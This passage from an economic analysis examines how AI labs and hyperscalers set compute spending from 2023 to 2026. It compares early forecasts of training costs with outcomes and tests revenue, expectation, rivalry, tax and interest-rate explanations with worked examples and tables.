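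Anthropic's contracts show spending and revenue driving each other in turn. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that plan and finds that lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before revenue jumped. The lenders relied on future sales and, for most of the money, on Broadcom or Google to cover part of any loss. They charged 8.5 percent interest on $4.5 billion lent towards TPU systems without such support, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the supported debt.

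Those TPU systems could not have caused much of the 2026 revenue surge. The lenders release the money as the systems arrive, and expected to have paid out about $24 billion of the $34.5 billion by summer 2027. Anthropic served its customers in 2026 mainly with computers ordered earlier, plus whatever it could rent at short notice. Those sales then supported larger orders. Epoch AI argues that revenue growth lets labs commit to more compute and makes investors more confident about lending.

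This year's sales depend partly on spending from one or two years ago, and this year's orders depend partly on this year's sales. This is what You and Bye call a compute feedback loop, in which revenue and spending rise together whichever rose first.

### Ordering compute before demand is known

Data centres take one to two years to arrange, so a lab has to guess its future sales when it orders and risks paying for capacity it can't sell.

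Suppose a lab sells $50 billion of AI a year and has to order next year's compute now. Each dollar of sales needs 60 cents of compute, about the same as at Anthropic in the third quarter. Demand next year has a 25 percent chance of staying at $50 billion, a 50 percent chance of doubling to $100 billion and a 25 percent chance of reaching $200 billion. The table gives the lab's profit in billions of dollars, before costs other than compute.

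| Sales it orders compute for | Compute bill | Profit if demand is 50 | Profit if demand is 100 | Profit if demand is 200 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 60 | −10 | 40 | 40 | 27.5 |
| 200 | 120 | −70 | −20 | 80 | −7.5 |

The middle order is best. An extra dollar's worth of capacity costs 60 cents whether or not anyone uses it, so it pays only if the chance of selling it is above 60 percent. The lab should order less than its expected demand of $112.5 billion and accept a 25 percent chance of turning away half its customers' demand.

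The best order changes if disappointed customers leave for a rival. If each dollar of sales the lab turns away also costs it $2 of later profit, the average results become −$105 billion, −$22.5 billion and −$7.5 billion, so the largest order now loses the least. Capacity is then worth ordering even if the chance of selling it is only a little above 20 percent.

However, the largest order could also bankrupt the lab. If it has $50 billion in cash and demand stays flat, it loses $70 billion and cannot pay. The largest order that it can survive in the worst case is:

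largest safe order = (cash + lowest likely sales) / compute cost per dollar of sales

The limit is (50 + 50) / 0.6, or enough compute for $167 billion of sales. It rises with the lab's cash and with the sales it can count on. Two labs with the same expectations would therefore place different compute orders if one already sold more.

In February 2026, Dario Amodei used similar reasoning when he warned about bankruptcy. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* that Amodei feared growth might be fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or come a year late. After two years, Anthropic's annualized revenue would be $250 billion in the first case and $100 billion in the second, instead of $1 trillion. If it had ordered compute in expectation of $1 trillion, its sales could not pay for most of that compute.

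Amodei was more confident about the pace of AI progress than about how soon revenue would follow. He thought AI equal to "a country of geniuses" in a data centre could arrive within one or two years, but that trillions of dollars in revenue might take another one to five. A lab could therefore be right about AI progress and still fail because it had ordered computing capacity too early. He accused unnamed rivals of "just doing stuff because it sounds cool".

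Anthropic's caution left it short of long-term capacity when sales grew faster than that capacity, so it had to buy expensive compute at short notice. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, and blamed the loss mainly on that compute. It would have broken even if the $5.0 billion of short-term compute had cost about 11 percent less. The loss was small compared with bankruptcy, but it doesn't include any sales Anthropic missed.

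Short-term compute is easier to cancel, and Anthropic was paying extra partly for that flexibility. Cape Fear Advisors found that either side can end Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice from early 2027, and that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are conditional or terminable.

About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver.

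Anthropic can meet its spending commitments for the next year even if revenue is weak. Of the $895 billion it has committed, $70 billion is due within 12 months, about the same as its annualized revenue. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover that $70 billion twice without any revenue. The risk lies in the larger payments due after that. On 19 November, Amodei still said it was difficult to predict how much compute Anthropic would need, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026).

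### Orders after growth slowed

OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion through October and November 2026. A lab that sets its budget by recent sales should order less compute when its revenue stops growing, but OpenAI does not appear to have announced a reduction by early December. In early September, before the pause, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI's compute plans at $750 billion, up from the $600 billion it had described to investors in February, though the two totals may cover different periods.

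This is weak evidence that OpenAI ignores its sales. Two flat months after a year of rapid growth may not have changed its managers' forecasts, and the company cannot easily cancel existing orders. Any effect on spending would appear first in the size of new contracts for 2028 and later.

Anthropic's purchase commitments kept growing as its sales growth slowed. Its 26 October filing disclosed commitments of as much as $750 billion. The amended filing a week later, which added third-quarter results, disclosed $895 billion, though the two totals may not cover exactly the same contracts. The slowdown was mild, since quarterly growth of 47 percent would still multiply revenue 4.7 times if it continued for a year.

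## How far spending outran the forecasting rules

By the end of 2026 there was enough data to check the forecasts that Carey, Cotra, Davidson and the XPT superforecasters made between 2018 and 2023. Cotra's forecasts for a single training run were close in 2024 and 2025. The superforecasters' forecasts were far too low, and the 2018 trend was far too high. None of the forecasters anticipated how much labs would spend on compute outside their largest runs.

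### What the largest runs cost

Epoch AI estimates the cost of a training run in two ways. The first adds the cost of electricity to the value that the chips, servers and networking equipment lose during the run, which gives about $40 million for GPT-4. The second multiplies the number of chips by the hours of use and a rental price, which gives about $100 million. Neither figure includes salaries, which Epoch AI estimates at 29 to 49 percent of the full cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

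OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 and released it in early 2025. For this model Epoch AI used the rental method, with a range for each input that has an 80 percent chance of containing the true value:

- 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips
- 90 to 165 days
- $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour

The geometric means of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip per hour, which give a cost of about $390 million. If the three errors are independent, the cost has an 80 percent chance of being between about $200 million and $750 million.

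The largest 2025 training run in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. If the chips ran at 40 percent of that speed and cost $2 an hour, the run cost about $700 million. Other reasonable speeds and prices give estimates from $400 million to $1.4 billion.

The 2026 figure is much less certain because labs disclose so little. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database and finds a roughly tenfold rise between GPT-4 and July 2026. That implies about $400 million by the first method, but the database covers only some models. OpenAI's budget suggests a higher figure. In 2024, about three-quarters of its compute bill went to research and development, a tenth of that research and development spending went to final runs, and GPT-4.5 accounted for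 four-fifths of the spending on final runs. If the same shares applied to the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, its largest run would cost about $3 billion.

Such a run was physically possible. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s. Using all of it for 100 days would cost about $7 billion at $2 per H100-hour.

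Estimates of growth also differ. Epoch AI found that the cost of frontier runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Its November 2026 dashboard gives 3.5-fold a year. The higher figure fits its other estimates for recent years, in which training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and the amount of computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year. But the rise Poleg reports is only about twofold a year. Either growth in the largest runs has slowed since GPT-4, or the most expensive runs are missing from the database.

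### Forecasts and outcomes

The table uses rental costs for 2024 and 2025. For 2026, it gives a range for a single run, from the published estimates to the figure inferred from OpenAI's budget.

| Level | Rule and year | Forecast or limit | Outcome | Outcome divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 2018 trend, for 2024 | $200 billion to $2 trillion | $0.4 billion | 1/500 to 1/5,000 |
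| Single run | Cotra, for 2024 | $0.25 billion | $0.4 billion | 1.6 |
| Single run | Cotra, for 2025 | $1 billion | $0.7 billion | 0.7 |
| Single run | Cotra, for 2026 | $1.3 billion to $1.4 billion | $0.4 billion to $3 billion | 0.3 to 2 |
| Single run | Tournament median, for 2024 | $0.035 billion | $0.4 billion | 11 |
| Single run | Tournament curve, for 2026 | $0.04 billion | $0.4 billion to $3 billion | 10 to 75 |
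| Single run | Davidson, yearly growth | 1.9-fold | 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold | 1.3 to 1.8, compounding every year |
| Lab | Cotra's range for a whole project, 2024 | $0.5 billion to $2.5 billion | $5 billion of research compute at OpenAI | 2 to 10 |
| Lab | All of the previous year's revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | $18 billion | $79 billion | 4.5 |
| Industry | 1 percent of US GDP, 2026 | $270 billion | $777 billion of hyperscaler capex | 2.9 |
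| Industry | Aschenbrenner, for 2026 | $500 billion | Nearly $1 trillion | About 2 |

Inflation since 2020 would lower the outcomes by about a fifth, which is too little to change the picture.

Carey had expected the 2018 trend to end, so its failure counts only against people who extended it. The superforecasters' error is harder to excuse, because GPT-4 came out less than five months after their tournament closed and, by either method, had cost more than their median forecast for the end of 2024. Even their high-end figure of $70 million was nearly six times too low. Their implied growth rate of about 8.5 percent a year was also far below the observed rate, so their error is still growing.

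Cotra's record is good, although her 2024 figure is calculated back from her 2025 forecast. The estimate for Grok 4 falls between her conservative and central figures for 2025, $300 million and $1 billion. When comparing the forecasts, Hadshar noted that Cotra's $1 billion was still more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive training run up to then. Most of that gap closed within about two years.

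Her forecast that spending on the largest run would grow only 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year from 2025 onwards looks less reliable. If the cost instead grows 2.4-fold a year from $700 million in 2025, it will reach nearly $10 billion in 2028, about four times her forecast.

The limit of 1 percent of GDP applied to a single training run, not to industry capex. The hyperscalers together have now spent almost 3 percent of GDP in a year, while the largest training run has probably cost about 0.01 percent of GDP or less. Carey and Cotra were right that companies could raise sums as large as the limit, but the companies spent the money on data centres that serve many customers and train many models.

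### Labs' total compute bills

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, Epoch AI reports. That puts 2025 spending at about $17 billion. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 support this estimate. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs that year went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier.

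Anthropic started much lower, at $433 million in 2023, by You's figures. Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026) reports that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure reached $7.33 billion in 2025, three times the 2024 amount. That figure comes from a draft of Anthropic's filing and replaces an earlier estimate of $6.8 billion from press reports. In the first half of 2026 the company spent another $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). With nearly $10 billion in the third quarter and the same in the fourth, the 2026 total would be about $29 billion.

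The filing also suggests that Anthropic's compute costs rose slightly as a share of revenue, rather than fell. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that compute and infrastructure took 55 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026 and 58 percent in the third quarter. Kahn's figures for the first half came to 74 percent, probably because they include other research costs.

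Anthropic's compute bill grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2026, and OpenAI's about threefold. Spending on the largest training runs may have grown almost as fast, but from a much lower level. OpenAI's 2024 research compute cost about 12 times as much as GPT-4.5's final run, and its whole compute bill was about 17 times as much. Cotra had expected a project's total cost, including salaries, to be 2 to 10 times the cost of its final run. Her range was a little low for OpenAI, partly because a lab's yearly research budget covers more than one project. According to Epoch AI, it also covers synthetic training data and basic research.

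Cotra forecast the cost of a single run, and her estimate for 2025 was slightly too high. Comparing it with OpenAI's total bill would make it seem too low by a factor of 17.

### A fixed share of last year's revenue

None of the early forecasters used a rule that tied spending to revenue, but what one would have predicted is easy to calculate. The benchmark here is 100 percent of the previous year's revenue, so the constant a is 1. That is the most a lab could spend on compute without outside money if its sales stayed flat and it had no other costs. Using a 50 percent share instead would double the ratios.

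All amounts are in billions of dollars. "Allowed" is the previous year's revenue and "spent" is the lab's total compute bill.

| Year | OpenAI, allowed | OpenAI, spent | Anthropic, allowed | Anthropic, spent | Combined gap | Combined spending divided by amount allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.03 | About 2.3 | About 0 | 0.4 | 2.7 | About 100 |
| 2024 | At most 2.0 | 7 | At most 0.09 | 2.4 | At least 7.3 | At least 4.5 |
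| 2025 | 3.7 | 17 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 20 | 5.9 |
| 2026 | 13.1 | 50 (planned) | 4.6 | About 29 | 61 | 4.5 |

Some of the entries are rough. OpenAI's 2022 revenue was $28 million, according to You and Bye. Its 2023 compute bill is estimated as a third of the 2024 figure, in line with its usual growth. The amounts allowed for 2024 are annualized revenue from around the end of 2023, which is higher than actual 2023 sales. OpenAI's annualized revenue was only $1 billion in August 2023. If each lab's actual sales were half the annualized figure, the combined ratio was about 9 in 2024 and has fallen every year.

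The dollar gap has widened every year and roughly tripled in each of 2025 and 2026. The ratio at Anthropic has fallen from at least 28 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and about 6 in 2026. At OpenAI it was at least 3.5 in 2024, 4.5 in 2025 and 3.8 in 2026.

These ratios are also the values of *a* that would have made the rule correct each year. A value of about 4 fits OpenAI reasonably well from 2024 onwards, although it means spending four times the previous year's sales. No single value fits Anthropic. Setting *a* to match each lab's 2025 spending would have produced a 2026 forecast of $59 billion for OpenAI, 18 percent above the planned amount. The forecast for Anthropic would have been $88 billion, three times too high, because the lab's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 and its compute bill didn't rise in proportion.

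Much of the remaining gap comes from the one-year lag. Anthropic's 2026 compute bill is six times its 2025 revenue but about 60 percent of its 2026 revenue. The ratio of compute spending to the previous year's revenue could keep falling next year. The $70 billion that Anthropic must pay within 12 months is about 1.4 times its expected 2026 revenue, though it may sign more contracts. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that about $448 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due before the end of 2030, which leaves an average of more than $110 billion a year after the first 12 months.

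The revenue-tied rule overestimates the cost of a single training run. Half of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would have paid for a $6.5 billion run in 2026, at least twice the cost inferred from its budget and about 16 times the highest published estimates. To match spending across the whole industry, the rule would have to set spending at many times revenue. Hyperscaler capex was about 34 times disclosed AI sales in 2024 and 21 times in 2025, using sales at the end of the previous year, though some of that capex was unrelated to AI.

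### Expected and observed growth in effective compute

The early models were wrong mainly about algorithmic progress, not spending. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's report, the blogger Scott Alexander finds that Cotra and Davidson were "pretty close" on spending and the price of computation. But they expected algorithms to become only about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the observed rate was about 200 percent. Alexander writes that they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it grew 10.7-fold.

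Alexander relied on John Crox's 2025 reassessment of Davidson's model, but Crox gives different totals, about 2.5-fold expected and 12-fold observed. The observed totals differ because Alexander puts growth in physical compute at 3.6-fold and Crox puts it at about 4-fold. Both then multiply by 3 to account for better algorithms.

The difference in expected growth is harder to explain. In Davidson's original settings, the share of world output spent on chips rises 19 percent a year, the share of chips used for training rises 55 percent, and world output rises 3 percent. Spending on the largest run therefore grows by a factor of

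1.19 × 1.55 × 1.03 = 1.9

Multiplying by 1.3 for algorithms gives 2.5, not counting any gain from cheaper computation. If a dollar also buys 45 percent more computation each year, the total becomes 3.6. Alexander's figure therefore probably includes cheaper chips and Crox's does not. The 3.6 could also be a mistake, because Alexander gives the same figure for the observed growth in physical compute.

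| Yearly growth factor | Expected, Crox | Observed, Crox | Expected, Alexander | Observed, Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 1.9 | About 4 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithms | 1.3 | 3 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.5 | About 12 | 3.6 | 10.7 |

(The 2.8 is Alexander's expected total divided by 1.3.)

The choice between Alexander's and Crox's figures matters because the error compounds. After five years, observed effective compute would be about 230 times the expected level using Alexander's figures and about 2,500 times using Crox's. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the yearly error using Alexander's figures and about half using Crox's.

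Alexander's favourable verdict on spending was reasonable given the data Crox used, in which spending grew 2.5-fold a year rather than the 1.9-fold Davidson forecast. The verdict is weaker given Epoch AI's newer estimate of 3.5-fold. If training compute is growing fivefold a year and algorithms are improving threefold, effective compute would be growing 15-fold. Spending would then account for about a third of the error in Davidson's forecast, up from a sixth.

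Cotra's low estimate for algorithms came mainly from one paper on image recognition. Researchers had found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68 percent a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder on a transformative system than on a narrow test. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy one. Her adjustment explains only about a third of the error, since 68 percent was already far below 200 percent. She had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

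The superforecasters predicted algorithmic progress more accurately than Cotra. Hadshar inferred from their answers that they expected the computation needed for a given result to halve every 1.6 years, an efficiency gain of about 54 percent a year. The question was only about image recognition, so they may not have expected general AI to improve that quickly.

By 2024 the superforecasters had underestimated spending on the largest training run by a factor of 11. Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2.3 a year, which compounds to 66 after five years. Her forecast of effective compute was therefore much too low, even though her forecast of spending was nearly right.

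## Which explanation the record supports

Expected returns explain the rise in AI companies' spending between 2023 and 2026 better than AI revenue, spare cash or rivalry does alone. Spending in those years was not a fixed multiple of past sales. But revenue mattered much more in 2026 than in 2024, and cash from older businesses determined which companies could build early without borrowing. Rivalry probably made budgets larger, though its effect is the hardest to measure.

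### Sales growth and the accelerator

Economists have a more careful version of the revenue-tied rule, called the accelerator. A company needs a certain amount of equipment for each dollar of yearly sales, so it buys more when sales grow:

I(t) = v × [Y(t) − Y(t−1)] + replacements

Here I(t) is investment, Y(t) is yearly sales, and v is the equipment needed per dollar of sales. If v is 2 and sales rise from $10 billion to $20 billion, the company needs $20 billion of new equipment. If sales then stay at $20 billion, it buys only replacements. Investment can therefore fall sharply while sales are at a record, whereas the revenue-tied rule would keep the budget steady.

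Alphabet is a convenient test because it publishes both its cloud revenue and its capex. The earlier estimate that $730 billion of capex has to earn $330 billion a year implies a v of about 2.2. In the last quarter of 2024, Google Cloud's annualized revenue was about $11 billion higher than a year before, which would require $24 billion of equipment. Alphabet's capex that year was $52.5 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, the year-over-year increase was $62 billion, which would require $138 billion of equipment, and Alphabet was spending at a rate of $206 billion a year.

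Growth in cloud sales accounts for a little under half of Alphabet's capex in 2024 and about two-thirds in 2026. Search, advertising and replacing old equipment explain some of the rest. The accelerator model fits 2026 better than 2024, but Google also sold more because it had more computers to rent, so part of the fit comes from investment raising sales.

### Share prices and Tobin's q

Tobin's q, the market value of a company's assets divided by their replacement cost, brings in expectations. If investors value assets at $2 for every dollar they cost to replace, new equipment should add more to a company's value than it costs. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, uses a common version:

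growth rate of capital = ψ × ln q − δ

Here ψ measures how strongly investment responds to q, and δ is the rate at which equipment loses value. If ψ is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, capital grows by about 2 percent a year when q is 1.5 and by about 11 percent when q is 2.

Those two values of q are close to the historical ones. Econbrowser's *q-theory in a Time of AI* reports that q for American nonfinancial companies was approaching 2 in mid-2025, compared with about 1.5 at the peak of the dot-com boom. However, standard q leaves software and research out of replacement cost. Adjusting for them lowers the 2025 figure to 1.35, below the 1.54 of early 2000, though Econbrowser warns that the adjustment is statistically shaky.

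The theory also depends on the value of the next data centre, while a share price reflects everything the company owns. The two match only under strict conditions, including perfect competition, and Google Search is far from perfectly competitive. Share price reactions to new spending plans are a closer measure of what the theory requires.

Those reactions varied widely in 2026. In January, Meta's shares rose more than 9 percent and Microsoft's fell 10 percent on the same day. Reuters' *Big Tech results show investor demand for payoffs from heavy AI spending* attributed the difference to strong sales at Meta and a disappointing cloud business at Microsoft. In February, Amazon's shares fell 5.5 percent after it announced its $200 billion plan, Bisnow reported, although Alphabet had nearly doubled its budget a day earlier without a sell-off. In April, Alphabet and Meta both said they would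 spend more, and in after-hours trading Alphabet rose almost 7 percent while Meta fell more than 6 percent, according to Fortune (2026).

By July investors had turned against Alphabet as well. Wittenstein and Vlastelica (2026) reported that its shares fell more than 7 percent in a day. Alphabet had just raised its budget again and disclosed its first quarter of negative free cash flow, according to UBS's *Tech earnings point to a broader AI trade*. Meta's shares fell 7.5 percent after its free cash flow dropped 91 percent.

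Companies announce capex budgets together with their earnings, so the effect of capex cannot be isolated from a single day's share price. The bachelor's thesis *AI capex guidance and stock returns* tries to separate the effects of the two announcements for five large technology companies from 2019 to 2025. It compares each share's movement with the movement expected from the wider market and controls for earnings surprises. Shares did better after companies lowered their capex plans than after they left them unchanged or unclear. Increases had no reliable effect. Shareholders do not seem to have thought that extra data centres were clearly worth their cost.

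Managers kept spending when share prices fell. After the July falls, Meta raised the bottom of its 2026 spending range from $130 billion to $135 billion, and in October Alphabet promised a significant increase for 2027. Hyperscalers had also kept spending after the fall in share prices set off by DeepSeek. Founders control most of the shareholder votes at Alphabet and Meta, so managers there can act on their own forecasts when shareholders disagree. The record therefore fits an expected-return rule based on managers' expectations much better than one based on share prices.

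### Optimistic companies and rich companies

The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) tests whether companies that are upbeat about AI invest more. The bank's economists counted the positive and negative words in every sentence about AI in public companies' earnings calls, subtracted the negative count from the positive one, and divided by the length of the call. They classified a company as AI-positive if its score was at least one standard deviation above the average for 2012 to 2025. Almost one in four companies met that standard by the third quarter of 2025.

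From the start of 2024, AI-positive companies accounted for all the growth in capex at American public companies, while the combined capex of the others fell slightly. In the first three quarters of 2025, investment grew about 25 percentage points faster at AI-positive companies.

This seems to strongly support the expectation-led explanation, but company size also mattered. The largest 1 percent of companies by assets supplied 10 of the 11 percentage points that AI-positive companies added to capex growth in 2025. Most of that came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Smaller AI-positive companies barely raised their investment, and many were presumably renting computers from those four. Spending may also cause optimism, since an executive who has just ordered $100 billion of equipment has an incentive to sound optimistic about it.

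Apple is one of the richest companies in the world, and the San Francisco Fed lists it as AI-positive, yet *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds no large increase in its AI capex. Spare cash and optimism about AI are therefore not enough to explain why Microsoft built more than Apple did.

Oracle is an exception in the opposite direction. The table uses 2025 cash flows from Wolf Street's *AMZN, GOOG, MSFT, META, ORCL Plan $700 Billion in Largely AI-Related Capex*. Oracle's cash flow is the five-company total minus the other four companies' cash flows. Its capex figures come from Wachter and Wachter. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the 2026 plans are midpoints.

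| Company | Capex 2023 | Plan for 2026 | Growth | Operating cash 2025 | 2026 plan divided by 2025 operating cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 220 | 4.2 times | 139 | 1.6 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 200 | 6.2 times | 165 | 1.2 |
| Microsoft | 28 | 170 | 6.0 times | 136 | 1.3 |
| Meta | 28 | 140 | 5.0 times | 115 | 1.2 |
| Oracle | 9 | 65 | 7.2 times | About 20 | About 3 |

(Microsoft's growth is somewhat overstated, because its 2023 figure leaves out finance leases. Amazon's is understated as a measure of AI spending, because its 2023 figure includes many warehouses.)

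Oracle's investment was not driven by spare cash. It had by far the least cash and raised its capex fastest, relying on customers' contracts and outside money, including a $50 billion financing programme in February 2026. Its credit rating was two steps above junk.

AI revenue is also a poor guide to which companies raised capex most. Microsoft disclosed the most AI revenue in early 2025, but its capex grew only about 30 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Meta, which had no large cloud business, raised its capex by 80 percent. Sales growth tracks capex growth better than the level of sales does, at least for the two companies that are easiest to compare. Google Cloud grew 103 percent and Alphabet's capex 114 percent, while Azure grew 48 percent. The accelerator model predicts this pattern, but two companies are a small sample.

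The influence of bold forecasts is clearer at the labs. Anthropic was heading for about $50 billion of revenue in 2026, well ahead of OpenAI, but its compute bill was only about $29 billion, compared with OpenAI's planned $50 billion. OpenAI had forecast enormous growth and ordered compute to match, while Amodei worried about ordering too much. Revenue may also have contributed to the gap, because the labs ordered much of their 2026 capacity when OpenAI was the larger company. New commitments have since shifted towards Anthropic, which now has higher sales. Its commitments reached $895 billion, more than the $750 billion OpenAI was planning in September, although the two figures may cover different periods.

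### Two firms that both overspend

Rivalry can make companies spend more than they would like. Suppose two firms compete for a market that will yield $120 billion of profit before data centre costs. Each can spend $20 billion or $50 billion on data centres. If they spend the same amount, they split the profit equally. If one spends more, it gets $100 billion and the other firm gets $20 billion. The table gives profits after data centre costs.

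| | Rival spends $20 billion | Rival spends $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Firm spends $20 billion | $40 billion each | Firm $0, rival $50 billion |
| Firm spends $50 billion | Firm $50 billion, rival $0 | $10 billion each |

Each firm earns $10 billion more by choosing the large budget, whatever its rival does. Both therefore spend $50 billion and earn $10 billion each. If both had held back, they would have earned $40 billion each, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit capacity.

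The result depends on the size of the market. If the market will yield only $60 billion, split in the same proportions, a firm does better with the small budget whatever its rival does. Rivalry amplifies the effect of high expectations on investment, but it is not a substitute for them.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, builds a fuller model of a contest in which a few winners take most of the revenue. The researchers calibrated it to company accounts and disclosed deals. In the model, investment is about 1.5 times the level that would be best for society, or about three times where demand responds less to price. If the factor of 1.5 applied to all the hyperscalers' capex in 2026, about $260 billion of the $777 billion would be excess. Because the model assumes a contest, it estimates the effect rivalry would have but does not test whether rivalry drove the spending.

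BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) suggests only that the belief that there will be few winners "may" partly drive the race. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes cloud companies' capital spending as partly defensive, because a company that stops investing may lose business customers and partnerships with AI labs. It adds that defensive spending can still destroy value if the new capacity earns little.

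Executives' statements, including Nadella's emails and Pichai's remark about the risk of underinvesting, support the rivalry explanation. But the clearest sign of rivalry would be companies cutting their budgets after a competitor cut its own, and no hyperscaler has yet made a cut that could test this.

### Tax deductions and government support

American tax law made equipment only slightly cheaper during the boom. Companies normally deduct the cost of servers from taxable profit over several years. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 let them deduct the full cost in the first year for equipment acquired after 19 January 2025. Under the previous schedule, they could immediately deduct 80 percent in 2023, 60 percent in 2024, 40 percent in 2025 and 20 percent in 2026.

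An earlier deduction is worth more because the company keeps the money for longer. At the 21 percent federal tax rate and a 10 percent discount rate, deducting $100 of servers immediately saves $21. Under the old rules for 2026, the deductions would have saved about $18.50 in today's money. The law therefore reduced the cost of servers by about 2.5 percent. Even if every 1 percent off the price led companies to buy 5 percent more, purchases would rise by only about 12.5 percent, far less than the 87 percent rise in hyperscaler capex in 2026.

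The effect on cash is larger. On $100 billion of servers installed in the United States, the new law raises the first-year deduction from $36 billion to $100 billion and postpones about $13 billion of tax. The delay helps a profitable hyperscaler stay within its funding limit, but a lab with no taxable profit has no tax to postpone in the year it buys servers.

The timing also counts against tax as a main cause. Capex at the four largest hyperscalers rose 55 percent in 2024, when companies could deduct less of their investment immediately than in 2023.

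Many states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. Where the tax is 6 percent, the exemption is worth more than twice as much as the change in federal law. But some of these exemptions are much older than the boom, and they probably affect where companies build more than how much they build. The federal government has also tried to speed up permits, which can reduce construction delays but does not create demand for data centres. Stargate was announced at the White House, but its backers planned to use private money.

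### Interest rates and transformative AI

Bond prices offer a way to check whether lenders share AI companies' expectations. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that transformative AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, whether it goes well or badly. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. So do people who expect to be dead. Lenders would demand a higher return in either case. A simple formula combines the two effects:

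r = ρ + γ × g + x

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, and x is the yearly risk of extinction. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 1 and no extinction risk, increasing expected growth from 2 to 10 percent raises the real interest rate from 3 to 11 percent.

In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

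The argument works well against a market that is confident of AGI soon. It is much weaker against one that gives AGI a modest chance. Suppose a bond will be worthless to its owner if transformative AI arrives, because by then everyone is either dead or fabulously rich. If lenders give that outcome a probability p within T years, the bond loses a fraction p of its value and its yearly yield rises by about

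−ln(1 − p) / T

A 5 percent chance raises the yield on a 30-year bond by 0.17 percentage points, a 20 percent chance by 0.74 points and a 50 percent chance by 2.3 points. Ordinary changes in inflation or government borrowing could easily hide the 0.17-point increase, and perhaps the 0.74-point one.

A data centre can be worth building at much lower odds. The one in the earlier example was worth building if the chance of AGI was above about 2 percent. The people ordering chips are also not the people buying government bonds. If managers at OpenAI were convinced that AGI is near while pension funds doubted it, yields would stay low throughout a boom caused by expectations.

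Uncertainty also holds yields down, because nervous people save more in safe assets. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-run growth averages about 7 percent a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point. As Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* points out, the model's central assumption is that AI companies' expectations are accurate.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings goods that nobody can buy today, such as a cure for ageing, people may save more to afford them. By contrast, Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a race to own wealth before AI arrives, in which one-year interest rates reach 10 to 16 percent. American rates have stayed far below that, so lenders as a group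 are not behaving as if such a race had begun.

### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how bond yields move when news about AI arrives, rather than whether they are high. The paper first appeared in 2025, and the July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Long-term Treasury yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell.

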